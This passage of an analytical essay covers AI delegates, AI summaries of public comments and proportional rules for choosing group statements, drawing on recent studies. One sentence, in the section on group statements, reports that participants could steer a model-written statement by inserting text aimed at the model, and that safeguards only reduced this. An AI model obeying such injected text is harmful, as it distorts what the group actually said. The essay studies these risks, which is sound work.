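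She could give a broad instruction, such as "vote on anything to do with the street as you think I would". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, suggests that the delegate should also consult her whenever it can't confidently work out her position. It could also guess her answers to practice questions and check them with her, so that she could learn how far to trust it and choose how often it should ask.

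This is a good idea, but it depends on the delegate recognising when it doesn't know enough. Habermolt's agents already join discussions only when they judge their memory sufficient, and they still wrote those near-identical openings. Pew's twins were also much less likely than real people to answer "not sure". A safer rule might list the subjects the delegate may handle alone and require it to ask about everything else, though too many questions would bring back the burden delegates are supposed to remove.

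It is harder to say whether consent also requires understanding how the delegate decides. Slater argues that people can't authorise decisions if they know nothing about the decisions or the reasons for them. He is writing about an imaginary AI that makes a whole society's laws, and concludes that it would have to explain its decisions at least well enough for some people to follow and pass the explanation on. He also thinks authorisation has to be given regularly. Hidalgo raises the possibility of putting an expiry date on people's stated preferences, which would help with this. What the shop owner said in March could lapse after a year unless she renewed it.

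Slater's condition seems right if it is not too strict. People authorise human representatives even though nobody knows how their brains produce their votes. They rely on a representative's record, the reasons she gives, and being able to replace her. Similarly, the shop owner should know how her delegate handles questions she hasn't considered, and should learn what it is going to say early enough to stop it. A generated explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with how it arrived at a vote. A list of the delegate's past votes, with the ones she disagreed with marked, may be more useful.

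Her permission also covers only her own delegate. She can approve its opinion without agreeing to the winning statement or to the rule used to pick it. The town would still need authority for that rule, for instance from its elected council.

### Following her views or judging her interests

In political theory, a delegate follows the views that constituents express, while a trustee uses her own judgement about what is good for them. A personal AI delegate could act as either, despite its name, so its owner needs to know which role it takes.

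Edmund Burke defended the trustee model in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol. "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," he told them, adding that a representative who gave up that judgment to please them would be betraying them. In *The Federalist Papers*, James Madison described representative government as delegating government to a few elected citizens. He warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge, which is a good reason to keep representatives close to their constituents' views. But Madison did not simply advocate the delegate model, since he also hoped that representatives would refine the public's opinions.

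In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Suyash Fulay, Jocelyn Zhu, Deb Roy and Michiel Bakker tested what happens when a language model acts as a delegate or as a trustee. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. They chose some policies on which people legitimately disagree, such as raising the minimum wage, and others on which experts largely agree, such as fluoridating water. As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote.

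In the trustee role, the model estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. A formula then added up the scores for each option:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ is the score for the next five, and so on. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. When α is 1, every period counts equally, and when it is lower, later periods count less and less.

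Suppose the model predicts that closing the main street to cars would give the shop owner a score of 30 for the first five years, while trade suffers, and 60 in every later period. Keeping it open would give her 50 throughout. Closure wins by 330 to 300 if α is 1, but loses by about 88 to 98 if α is 0.5. Her trustee's vote therefore depends on the value of α, which she has probably never heard of, and on the model's guesses about her trade 25 years from now.

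Fulay and colleagues also used a simpler rule, with one short-term and one long-term score, and averaged the results of the two rules. The table shows the percentage of votes for two of the policies when the models acted as delegates and when they acted as trustees giving heavy weight to the long term.

| Policy | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase immigration into the United States (contested) | 59 → 77 | 46 → 92 | 66 → 98 | 64 → 100 |
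| Restrict carbon emissions (experts largely agree) | 68 → 98 | 79 → 100 | 75 → 100 | 77 → 100 |

The researchers had also asked each model for its own view, without any biography. Across the contested policies, the share of votes that matched this default view was higher with trustees than with delegates, rising from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. The default was more often liberal than conservative, so the change mostly affected imaginary Republicans, whose votes matched it 19% of the time with delegates and nearly 62% with trustees. Among Democrats the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. People with low incomes also moved much further towards the model's view than people with high incomes.

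Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which trustees bring people closer to experts on settled questions but increase bias on contested ones. But every model's default already agreed with the experts on every settled question, so a trustee that always voted for that default would have produced much the same pattern. The experiment therefore can't show that the models identified what was good for each person. A better test would use questions on which the model's default is wrong and a person's circumstances clearly support the opposite answer.

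The models are now old, and the voters were imaginary, so nobody could say whether the trustees had served them well. Newer models may be better at reasoning about individual circumstances, though the shift on contested policies was greater in the larger model of each pair. For now, the results are a reason for a delegate to follow its owner's views by default. If it thinks she is making a mistake, it can tell her why and let her decide. This keeps most of the benefit of the independent judgement Burke wanted from representatives, without casting her vote against her views.

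### When thousands of delegates make the same mistake

A model's bias can also affect votes when the model is only trying to predict what people want. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two models short profiles of people who had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, and asked which major-party candidate each person chose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted about 85% of the 2020 votes correctly, and its estimate of the overall Democratic share was only 3 points off. But it put the Democratic share among men almost 11 points too low, and made the gap between men and women more than three times its real size.

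With 1,000 delegates and an accuracy of 85%, 150 residents get the wrong vote. If 75 of the errors favour closing the street and 75 favour keeping it open, they cancel out. If 40 favour closure and 110 oppose it, closure loses a net 70 votes, or 7 percentage points, which could easily change the result. Each affected resident can discover only that her own delegate got one vote wrong. Finding the pattern requires comparing delegates across the whole town, which only the operator can do by default.

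Two obvious remedies did badly. Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer made little difference, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Qi and colleagues also tried telling it not to under-represent the preferences of each voter's racial or ethnic community. In 2020 this roughly doubled the error for Native Americans, from 12 to 26 points, although that group had only 89 people.

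Leaving information out of the profile sometimes reduced errors for particular groups. Removing gender cut Claude's largest error for either gender by 42%, and removing education cut its largest error for any educational group by 64%, with almost no change in accuracy. Removing race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by 42% and left the predicted Democratic share among Black voters 18.5 points too low. An operator therefore can't assume that removing all sensitive information will make the result fair.

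Qi and colleagues used survey records from voters who had not authorised a delegate or talked to one. An agent that has interviewed its owner has far more than six facts about her. The risk is greatest on questions the interview didn't cover, because the model has to infer her answers.

Delegates that argue can also give their owners unequal influence. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents for simulated people, who each wanted a different division of a budget. The result came closer to a person's wishes if her agent spoke later, or if she told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state her preferences in numbers. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Even if everyone has a delegate, people who can afford a better one could therefore have more influence, as with lawyers.

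Owners have an incentive to exploit this. In the experiment with real people, those with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred using an agent to joining the discussion themselves, and one participant complained that a more accommodating agent had been "steamrolled". If everyone demands a stubborn delegate, discussions may get longer without anyone gaining. Counting rankings, as Habermolt does, limits the advantage of long messages because each agent submits only one ranking.

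### Taking part without being there

The case for delegates is strongest for people who now have no say. A night cleaner can't attend a 7 p.m. hearing, and most residents won't read a 40-page parking plan. AI Frontiers describes hypothetical ballots with hundreds of items, which people could handle with a delegate's help. It also notes that turnout is often lower among poorer people. If everyone had equally good delegates, that gap in turnout might shrink.

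But most of the added participation may come from the delegates rather than the people they represent. In Habermolt's comparison of opinions, delegates produced 766 autonomously, and 33 came from an interview on the topic. A council that hears from 1,000 delegates about parking could easily believe that 1,000 people have thought about the issue.

People also form their opinions partly by arguing with each other, as the members of ISAIAH did when they decided to stay together. AI Frontiers warns that citizens who let their proxies argue for them and report the result lose this exchange, and may start to believe the proxy's version of what they think. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI should help citizens express their views and understand one another's, but should not speak for them. Hidalgo hopes instead that the votes of a "congress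 of avatars" will give people something to debate.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether delegated discussion changes people's minds. Anthis and colleagues asked people how they would divide the budget before and after each discussion. Their answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The small difference may not mean that people lose little by being absent, because the other participants were AI agents in both cases and nobody could be persuaded by another person. Some of the movement may also come from people answering the same question inconsistently. Low and colleagues say that Habermolt can't yet show whether delegated discussion changes its users' minds either.

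Anthis and colleagues also found that how accurately people thought their agent had represented them accounted for virtually none of the extra satisfaction they got from joining the discussion themselves. This result is harder to explain by preference matching, because people seem to have valued taking part for some reason other than getting their opinions across.

What an owner loses by using a delegate therefore depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have ignored the question, she loses little and gains a vote. But if she would have gone to the meeting, she misses the discussion, and the people there don't hear from her. That may be a fair exchange when the question is the charge on delivery vans. At a meeting about closing the street, though, she might have talked with the man who drives his mother to the pharmacy, and either of them might have changed their mind.

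## Summarising what people said, and whose views are lost

A resident who writes to the council about the main street states her own opinion, so nobody has to predict it or send an agent to express it. If the town office publishes a summary of the letters, its authority to speak for the writers depends on fidelity, meaning that real people contributed and the text conveys what they said. Each writer can test this by looking for her own point in the summary. But a one-page summary can't include everything in a thousand letters, and a point can be lost at several stages for different reasons.

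### From a pile of comments to a page

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a highly controversial project to redraw school zones in a US school district of about 50,000 students. The district collected about 8,400 survey responses and 170 hours of recorded discussion. Language models turned part of this material into 124 short first-person stories for the community to read, and people checked and edited the models' work. Running the models cost about $250.

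**Sorting.** The survey answers and transcripts yielded 15,104 quotes, each labelled by topic and type. Only the 2,480 labelled as stories or personal experiences, about one in six, could go into the published stories. The team had a reason to prefer experiences, because readers in its experiment gave more respect and trust to narratives built mainly on experience than to those built mainly on opinion. But the stories would leave out a parent who wrote only "leave the boundaries alone", however many others agreed with her. In the town, the same rule would include the man who drives his mother to the pharmacy but not the neighbour who just likes driving.

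Sorting also means deciding what counts as a separate comment. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations. A 2017 proceeding on internet rules drew about 25 million comments, many of them copies of a campaign's template. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and analysed representative ones from each group. This keeps the template's argument but not the number of people who sent it, and it can lose a sentence that one sender added about her own life.

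To group quotes by theme, Overney and colleagues first had models propose 1,048 themes, which a team member cut to 190 with a model's help. Another model then assigned each quote to themes three times, and the team kept only the assignments that were the same every time. This reduces errors, but a quote that could reasonably fit several themes is probably the most likely to end up under none.

Many comments seem to fit more than one reasonable summary. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 real comments on a federal rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 91% to 96% of the time. But when each model chose its own label for the main argument, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments. One convenience-store worker wrote that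 the rule didn't suit small shops and would make fresh food spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden" and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled it "inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but an official who reads only the totals would see one more complaint about business if the first were used, and one more about wasted food if the second were.

Some of the disagreement may be about wording, although the researchers tried to merge labels that meant the same thing. Giving the models 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts raised full agreement to 30%. Najera and colleagues think the fixed list mostly hides the ambiguity, because a comment that makes two arguments still gets one label.

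**Selecting.** Each of the school district's stories drew on three to five quotes that fitted together. Even with five quotes each, the 124 stories could include only 620 of the 2,480 quotes, and a quote that fits awkwardly with the others is easy to leave out. Systems that select the comments with the broadest support pose a more obvious risk to minorities. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) draws on voting theory for rules that protect them, which the next section discusses. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that on large platforms the software has incomplete information about support and must estimate the rest.

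**Rewording.** Lazar and Manuali cite a trial in which models summarised comments sent to a US government agency and often changed their meaning in subtle but significant ways. For example, a summary might turn "I could live with closure if the buses still ran" into "supports closure, with continued bus service". *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found larger changes when models rewrote people's texts on political topics. Some texts switched from supporting a proposal to opposing it, or the reverse. Common automatic scores for summaries count overlapping words, so Lazar and Manuali suspect that a missing "not" may hardly affect them.

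The narrator of a composite may also combine views that no real person holds together. As with the swimming pool, the combination can be unpopular even when each view in it is popular.

Rewording can also happen before a letter reaches the office, if the resident asks a chatbot to write it. Spangher and colleagues compared comments that models wrote on proposed federal rules with those people had sent. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's points were procedural, compared with 16% of people's, and only 5% opposed the proposal, compared with 30% of people's. Personal experience made up 0.8% of the model's points and 5.8% of people's. A resident who wants to stop a street plan but asks only for "a letter about the street plan" may end up sending the council a polite request for clearer timelines. She should get a better letter if she tells the chatbot her own story.

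### Space for people and space for reasons

Suppose all 1,000 adults in the town write in, and the office has 500 words to summarise their letters. If each camp gets space in proportion to its size, the 200 supporters of weekend closure get 100 words and the other two camps get 200 each. That is half a word per letter, even for the one from a volunteer firefighter, who points out that the lane behind the church is too narrow for a fire engine, so bollards on the main street would cut off the houses there.

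A summary of reasons would give her at least a sentence. It would also mention parking once, however many people had written about it.

Proportional fidelity suits a reader who wants to know how opinion divides, such as a councillor wondering whether a plan has enough support. *WARP* (2026) tests generated answers about a community's opinions this way. It gives the judging model the real distribution and instructs it to treat an answer as misleading if the answer gives a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority. Reason-based fidelity suits someone who has to design the scheme or find out what is wrong with it. An engineer deciding where to put the bollards needs the firefighter's letter and has little use for the totals. US federal agencies partly follow this standard because courts require them to respond to significant comments.

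A summary written to one standard misleads readers who assume it follows the other. A campaign can dominate a proportional summary by sending a thousand copies of one letter. In a summary of reasons, "residents raised concerns about emergency access" suggests that many people raised them, even if only one firefighter did. The office could avoid most of this confusion by giving the figures first and then the reasons, with the number of letters behind each. Counting the views before writing the summary would help get those numbers right. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes a similar approach, combining people's beliefs in a separate step before the summary.

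The choice of standard also affects which systems look fair. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) compared a proportional measure with one called equal coverage and got very different results for the same models. In its example of product reviews, a summary is fair under equal coverage if it mentions about the same share of the distinct positive opinions as of the distinct negative ones. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) likewise treats equal fairness and ratio fairness as separate tests for summaries of political news. The council therefore can't learn much from an operator's advertisement of "fair summaries" unless the operator names the standard.

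### How well minority opinions survive

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of whether people's opinions make it into generated summaries. The researchers chose ten questions, on subjects from tariffs and refugees to tipping, and collected 300 written answers to each from people in the United States. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, read a summary, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral it was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and compared it with a second summary.

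Checking every summary against every opinion by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers trained a small model to predict people's ratings. Its scores correlated only moderately with real people's ratings, at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge reached about 0.20.

The researchers then had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 answers at a time. Average scores across the four ratings ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the number of answers rose to about 100 and then levelled off. The order of the answers made no clear difference.

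To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one about whether US tariffs would do good or harm and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first counted everyone who, when asked, said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. The second used software that compares the meanings of texts to find answers unlike others on the same side or the same topic, such as one saying that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%, since people can misjudge how unusual their opinions are.

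Both kinds of minority opinion generally scored lower for representativeness than the rest. For people who felt they were in a minority, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For unusual answers it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Answers picked at random differed from the rest by 0.002 at most, so chance doesn't explain the gaps. When the researchers looked for unusual answers to all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036.

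The numbers look tiny partly because the scale compresses eight rating points into the range from 0 to 1. Converted back, the largest gap is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and the average across the ten questions is about 0.3. On average, then, minority opinions still appear in these summaries, but the people who hold them would recognise themselves somewhat less.

Whether that is a fault depends on the standard used to judge the summary. A proportional summary ought to give a rare view less space, and few readers of a report on AI need to know that one respondent uses it to ferment kombucha. The researchers didn't test whether minorities got less than their proportional share, or whether the neglected answers contained important reasons. A council that wants a summary of reasons should still worry, because the firefighter's letter is the kind that the software would flag as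 unusual.

The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Najera and colleagues tested two newer models and two older ones on sorting comments into the experts' categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human coding 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 63%, compared with 55% and 41% for the older models. So the newer models seem to be better at identifying arguments, though still not reliable. The test didn't measure whether rare arguments survive in a finished summary, so it can't show whether the gap has closed.

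### When a summary has to become one position

A group statement is harder to get right than a summary, because it has to combine what people wrote into a single position expressed as "we". Gudiño-Rosero tested how reliably such statements follow the group's majority, using opinions from the British experiment with the Habermas Machine, in which groups of about five people answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. A classifier labelled each opinion and each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and Gudiño-Rosero compared each statement's label with the majority position in the group. Without any interference, 56% of the Habermas Machine's statements didn't match the majority position. For three small, more recent models, the figure was between 56% and 63%.

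This is less bad than it sounds, because a common-ground statement isn't meant to report the majority view. If three people want a higher minimum wage and two don't, the statement should support the increase under this test, and a decent compromise might well be classed as ambiguous. But anyone who reads "we" as "most of us" would often be wrong. Participants could also manipulate a statement by inserting text aimed at the model, most easily when the group was evenly split. Safeguards reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

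In another experiment, Gudiño-Rosero built agents from the legislative records of Swiss members of parliament and had the agents for each party write joint statements. These covered more of the differences within a party than its official press releases did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. But he warns that a statement can include a minority's concerns and still hide disagreement. "We want a lively street that works for shops, pedestrians and drivers" would reflect every resident's concerns, but the council couldn't tell from it that 400 people want the opposite of what another 400 want.

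### Holding a model to a higher standard than a clerk

The Swiss press releases show that people leave things out too, though a party has its own reasons for projecting unity. A town clerk with a week to read a thousand letters will get tired, skim, and remember the letter from her neighbour. Even careful readers don't provide a fixed standard. When Najera and colleagues showed their human annotator the models' labels for 40 comments, the annotator changed 21 of the original labels. Nine of the new labels used a framing that no model had offered in the first round. The minority study included no summaries by people, so it doesn't show whether a council's clerk would do better.

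Lazar and Manuali accept that human summarisers are biased but want models held to a higher standard. They argue that people's biases are likely to cancel out over enough summaries, since each person can process only so much, while one model's biases can affect a vast number of cases. They add that a higher standard makes sense because developers can work directly on a model's abilities.

Suppose 100 towns each receive a few letters about wheelchair access, and each town has its own clerk summarise its letters. If each clerk has a 20% chance of missing the point, about 20 summaries will leave it out and 80 will include it. If all 100 towns use the same model with the same instructions, and it tends to miss that kind of point, nearly every summary could leave it out. Another model might include it every time, so the average error need not be any higher. But with a shared model, wheelchair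 users could be left out every time, and no neighbouring town would have a better summary to show what was missing.

The argument is weaker for a single town. A resident whose letter the clerk ignored gains nothing from an opposite mistake in another town. Clerks may also share biases, for instance if most have similar jobs and backgrounds, and then their errors won't cancel out across towns.

Switching to a competitor's model may not help much. In the minority study, the average gap for unusual answers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, which came from six developers. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) measured how much models differ on questions without a uniquely correct answer, and found that sixteen models provided the equivalent of fewer than two distinct voices. The models in Najera and colleagues' study did choose very different labels for the same comments,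 so models don't agree in every respect. But they may still all tend to neglect unusual views, even when they disagree about how to label common ones.

Because a model repeats its errors, researchers can look for them before anyone relies on it. They can give it the same letters hundreds of times, with and without the point about wheelchairs, which would be impractical with a clerk. This is the best reason for the higher standard. A model for wide use should therefore have to pass tests for views that it regularly drops, even if its summaries are better on average than a clerk's. In the meantime, a town whose clerk has time to read only a third of the letters might reasonably use an imperfect model and have her read the letters that it flags as unusual.

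Citations make some of this checking easier. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that summarises what people said at council meetings and links to their comments. Among 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who agreed that their own voice is heard in local government rose from 28% to 46% after they used the tool. This result describes how participants felt and doesn't show that the summaries were complete. Only 12% of users interacted with the citations in Overney and colleagues' stories.

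Even if every sentence in the summary cites the letter it came from, the citations don't show which letters were left out. To show that, the office would need to list every letter alongside the part of the summary that covers it. The firefighter could then look up her letter, find nothing next to it, and ring the office before anyone installs the bollards.

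## Choosing a set of statements by a proportional rule

The firefighter can learn from the office's list that the summary left out her letter, but the list doesn't give her any right to be included. A rule for choosing statements can give residents that right, at least when enough of them agree with each other. Residents then wouldn't have to trust whoever drafted the published text, because the procedure would treat them all alike and they could know in advance what it guarantees.

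Proportional rules come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. The theory usually starts from a short, fixed list of options, like the candidates in an election. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends it to cases where the options are all the statements that anyone could write. The paper uses the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example of what a fixed list can miss. Voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, even though a compromise might have had much more support.

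No procedure can look through every possible statement, so this one relies on answers to two kinds of question, or "queries":

- **Discriminative query:** how highly would this person rate this statement?
- **Generative query:** for this group of people and a number r, which statement has the highest possible r-th highest rating within the group?

The number r sets how many people a statement has to appeal to. For a group of 1,000 people, setting r to 1,000 selects the statement whose least satisfied reader is as satisfied as possible, which is likely to be bland. Setting r to 1 selects a statement that delights one person. Setting r to 200 selects the statement that best pleases some group of 200 people.

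Fish and colleagues first prove what the procedure guarantees if both queries are answered perfectly. They then test how close a language model comes to answering them perfectly. Only the tests will need repeating when better models arrive, because the proof doesn't depend on which model is used.

### What the rule guarantees

The guarantee is a condition called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the procedure assigns each person one statement from the slate, and each statement gets an equal share of n/k people, give or take rounding. Write u_i(α) for person i's rating of a statement α, and ω(i) for the statement assigned to person i. The slate meets the condition if, for some assignment of this kind, no group S, statement α and rating level θ satisfy all of the following:

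- S has at least n/k members;
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for every person i in S;
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every person i in S.

A group can complain if it is big enough to deserve a statement, every member rates the statement they were given below θ, and the group can name another that every member rates at θ or higher. The statement it names can be one nobody has written yet.

The equal shares prevent a small group from taking over the slate. Suppose there are three people and three statements, and two of the people agree with each other but not with the third. If any number of people could share a statement, a slate with one statement for the pair and two for the third person would pass. Older conditions prevent this by giving people credit for every statement on the slate that they like. Fish and colleagues object that this can reward blandness. Suppose two people each rate a statement about their own situation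 at 3, and both rate two vaguer statements at 2. Under the older conditions the two vaguer statements win, because they give each person a total of 4. Balanced justified representation requires the two specific statements.

### Five rounds for the town

Residents might rate three possible statements about the main street as follows, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Residents | "Keep it open" | "Close it at weekends" | "Close it fully" |
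|---|---|---|---|
| 400 who want it open | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 200 who want weekend closure | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 400 who want full closure | 0 | 3 | 6 |

With a slate of five statements, a group needs 200 members to have a claim, and exactly 200 people want weekend closure. A slate with two "keep it open" statements and three "close it fully" statements therefore fails. However the office assigns people to statements, every weekend supporter gets one she rates at 2, although all 200 would rate the weekend statement at 6.

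Fish and colleagues' process avoids this by building the slate in rounds:

1. Find the statement whose 200th-highest rating among the remaining residents is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Assign it to the 200 remaining residents who rate it highest, and set those residents aside.
4. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

In the first round the three statements tie, because at least 200 people rate each of them at 6. If the process picks full closure, 200 of its supporters leave and the other 800 residents go on to the next round. No matter how the process breaks the ties, it ends with two statements for keeping the street open, one for weekend closure and two for full closure.

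The proof that this always works is short. Take any group of at least 200 residents who all rate some statement at 4 or higher. Five rounds set everyone aside, so some round must be the first to remove a member of this group. The whole group was still present when that round began, so the process could have picked their shared statement, and its 200th-highest rating was at least 4. The process picked the statement with the highest 200th-highest rating, so all 200 people it removed must rate that statement at 4 or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group, so the group can't complain that every member got a statement they rate below 4. The same argument works for any rating level and any number of people or statements.

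It also shows that the condition is weak, since a group has no valid complaint if even one member is satisfied, even when the other 199 dislike what they got. The threshold is also abrupt. If a single weekend supporter switched to supporting full closure, the remaining 199 would be too few to complain, and the slate with nothing for them would pass.

Choosing the number of statements gives the office a lot of power. If it asks for four, a group needs 250 members. With the ratings above, the process would pick one statement for keeping the street open, one for full closure and two for weekend closure, because the people left after two rounds are too divided to agree on anything else. But a slate with two statements for keeping the street open, two for full closure and none for weekend closure would also meet the condition. With the same ratings, going from five statements to four raises weekend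 closure's share of the process's slate from a fifth to a half, but removes the guarantee that it appears at all.

A slate has one clear advantage over a single statement written as "we". In the swimming pool example, each third of the town had a consistent view, but the majority opinions contradicted one another. Three statements, one for each third, would give the council three positions, each consistent in itself, though the council would still have to decide whether to build the pool.

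### Getting the answers from a model

Fish and colleagues tested the discriminative query by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, predict how people would rate a statement on a scale from 0 to 6. For each person, the model was given written answers to a survey about abortion and ratings of four other statements, with the person's reasons. Across 100 people, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points. The process only compares ratings, so their order matters more than their exact values. When two real ratings differed, the model's predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The figure was still 83.3% when the ratings were two people's ratings of the same statement, so the accuracy didn't come only from identifying popular statements.

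*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models' ability to predict what people will think of new statements looks weak, especially on contested topics, where the method would be most useful. Fish and colleagues' result on abortion is some evidence against this, since abortion is a highly contested topic. But their model had long answers and several ratings from each person to learn from, and a town office with a pile of short letters would have much less.

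The generative query was harder because GPT-4o was bad at working out which people could agree on a statement, though it was good at writing one for a suitable group. An earlier model, GPT-4, tended to write bland statements for large groups, probably because it wrote them to be acceptable to everyone. Fish and colleagues therefore used clustering software to find people with similar views and had the model write a candidate statement for each cluster. Predicted ratings then determined which candidate joined the slate. It isn't possible to search every statement, so nobody knows how much better a perfect answer would be.

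A perfect generative query also needs information about every participant at once, and a whole country's opinions won't fit into a model's input. Fish and colleagues proved that if each query can cover only somewhat fewer than n/k people, no process can guarantee the condition for every conceivable population. The populations for which the guarantee fails are contrived, with a vast number of statements that each appeal only to one small set of people. When opinions have more structure, such as varying along a few dimensions like religious to secular, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population. However, the required sample grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, and for a slate of five, the constants in the proof put it in the millions.

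### Two slates and what people thought of them

The two versions of the paper report different trials of the whole process. The earlier trial took place in November 2023, with money from the OpenAI programme that Farrell criticises. Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, used GPT-4 to produce five statements, and had a new sample of 100 people rate them. They then matched these raters to the statements so that each statement represented 20 people. Of the 100, 93 said their statement captured their view "mostly" (18) or "perfectly" (75).

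That is a very good result, though the topic made it easier. Four of the five statements called for privacy or for users' control over their data. Of the original 100 participants, 72 had raised one of those themes without prompting, so the model didn't invent them. But when most people want roughly the same thing, a slate doesn't have to be very proportional to please them.

The later version of the paper replaced this trial with one on abortion policy, using GPT-4o and two new samples of 100. In the second sample, 84 of the 100 people felt well represented, down from 93 in the earlier trial. But people disagree far more about abortion, and the researchers had switched to a stricter scale, on which five of the seven levels were degrees of approval, from "moderately" to "exceptionally". The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the method got worse.

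The abortion slate had three statements in favour of legal abortion, one against it in most cases, and a more moderate one that accepted it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. This fits the people surveyed fairly well. About 60 of the original 100 had most liked one of two example statements supporting legal abortion. About eight had preferred to allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but the slate had no statement for them because a group needed 20 members to be entitled to one.

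For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the survey answers and asked it for five beliefs that people in the United States might hold. It wrote only two statements in favour of legal abortion, but included one for a time limit. That slate might suit a reader who cares more about the range of views than about their proportions.

The people in the second sample rated both slates, so the researchers could look for groups with grounds for complaint. At most 6 people preferred any one of GPT-4o's statements to the statement the process had assigned them, and at most 12 preferred any one of the process's statements to their assigned statement from GPT-4o. A violation requires 20 people, so the process did better, but GPT-4o's slate also passed, even though it had no proof behind it. The check was also narrow because it tried only five alternatives to each slate, while the condition covers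 every statement that anyone could write.

### Wrong answers and word limits

A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length. Each group's share of the words should match its share of the people. With 500 words for the whole town, any 40 people who agree can claim a statement of 20 words. A small group can therefore get a statement onto the slate by keeping it short, though the firefighter alone still has too few words for one.

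The new process starts by requiring the top rating on the scale. It looks for a statement within the word limit that as many of the remaining people as possible would rate that highly, and adds it if those people's combined word allowances cover its length. When no statement qualifies, the process lowers the required rating and tries again.

The sequel also works out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. It uses four numbers:

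- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- γ is the share of the best statement's supporters that the model's own statement is sure to attract.
- δ is how far those supporters' ratings may fall below the level requested.
- μ allows for the model's habit of writing less than the word limit permits, and is 1 if it has no such habit.

With these errors, a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large as before to have a guaranteed claim, and every member's assigned statement must fall more than 2β + δ points short of the level they all give the alternative. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no process using equally unreliable answers can reduce the 2β + δ margin, and that none can reduce the required group size by much.

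Suppose that β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1. A group that needed 200 members now needs 250, and its shortfall must exceed three points. The town's weekend supporters are no longer protected. Real errors are probably larger, because β is the largest error and GPT-4o's average error in the abortion survey was 0.93. If β were 2, the guarantee would allow a shortfall of at least four points on a scale whose ends are six points apart.

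These are worst cases. Boehmer and colleagues simulated populations of 60 people and looked for violations of the original, strict condition. With perfect answers, the more thorough version of their process never violated it. With small errors, including predicted ratings that were off by up to one point, it violated the condition in 45 of 100 populations, and with errors about twice as large, it did so in all 100. The violations were generally much milder than the proof allows.

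The researchers then tried the process in a program called PROSE, which uses GPT-4o, on three sets of online drug reviews and the comments of 41 people on improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. In a separate set of predictions, GPT-4o estimated how people would rate their statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The average predicted rating was between 3.4 and 3.9 for PROSE and between 2.5 and 3.3 for four simpler methods, one of which just asked GPT-4o for a proportional slate. None of the reviewers or residents saw the results.

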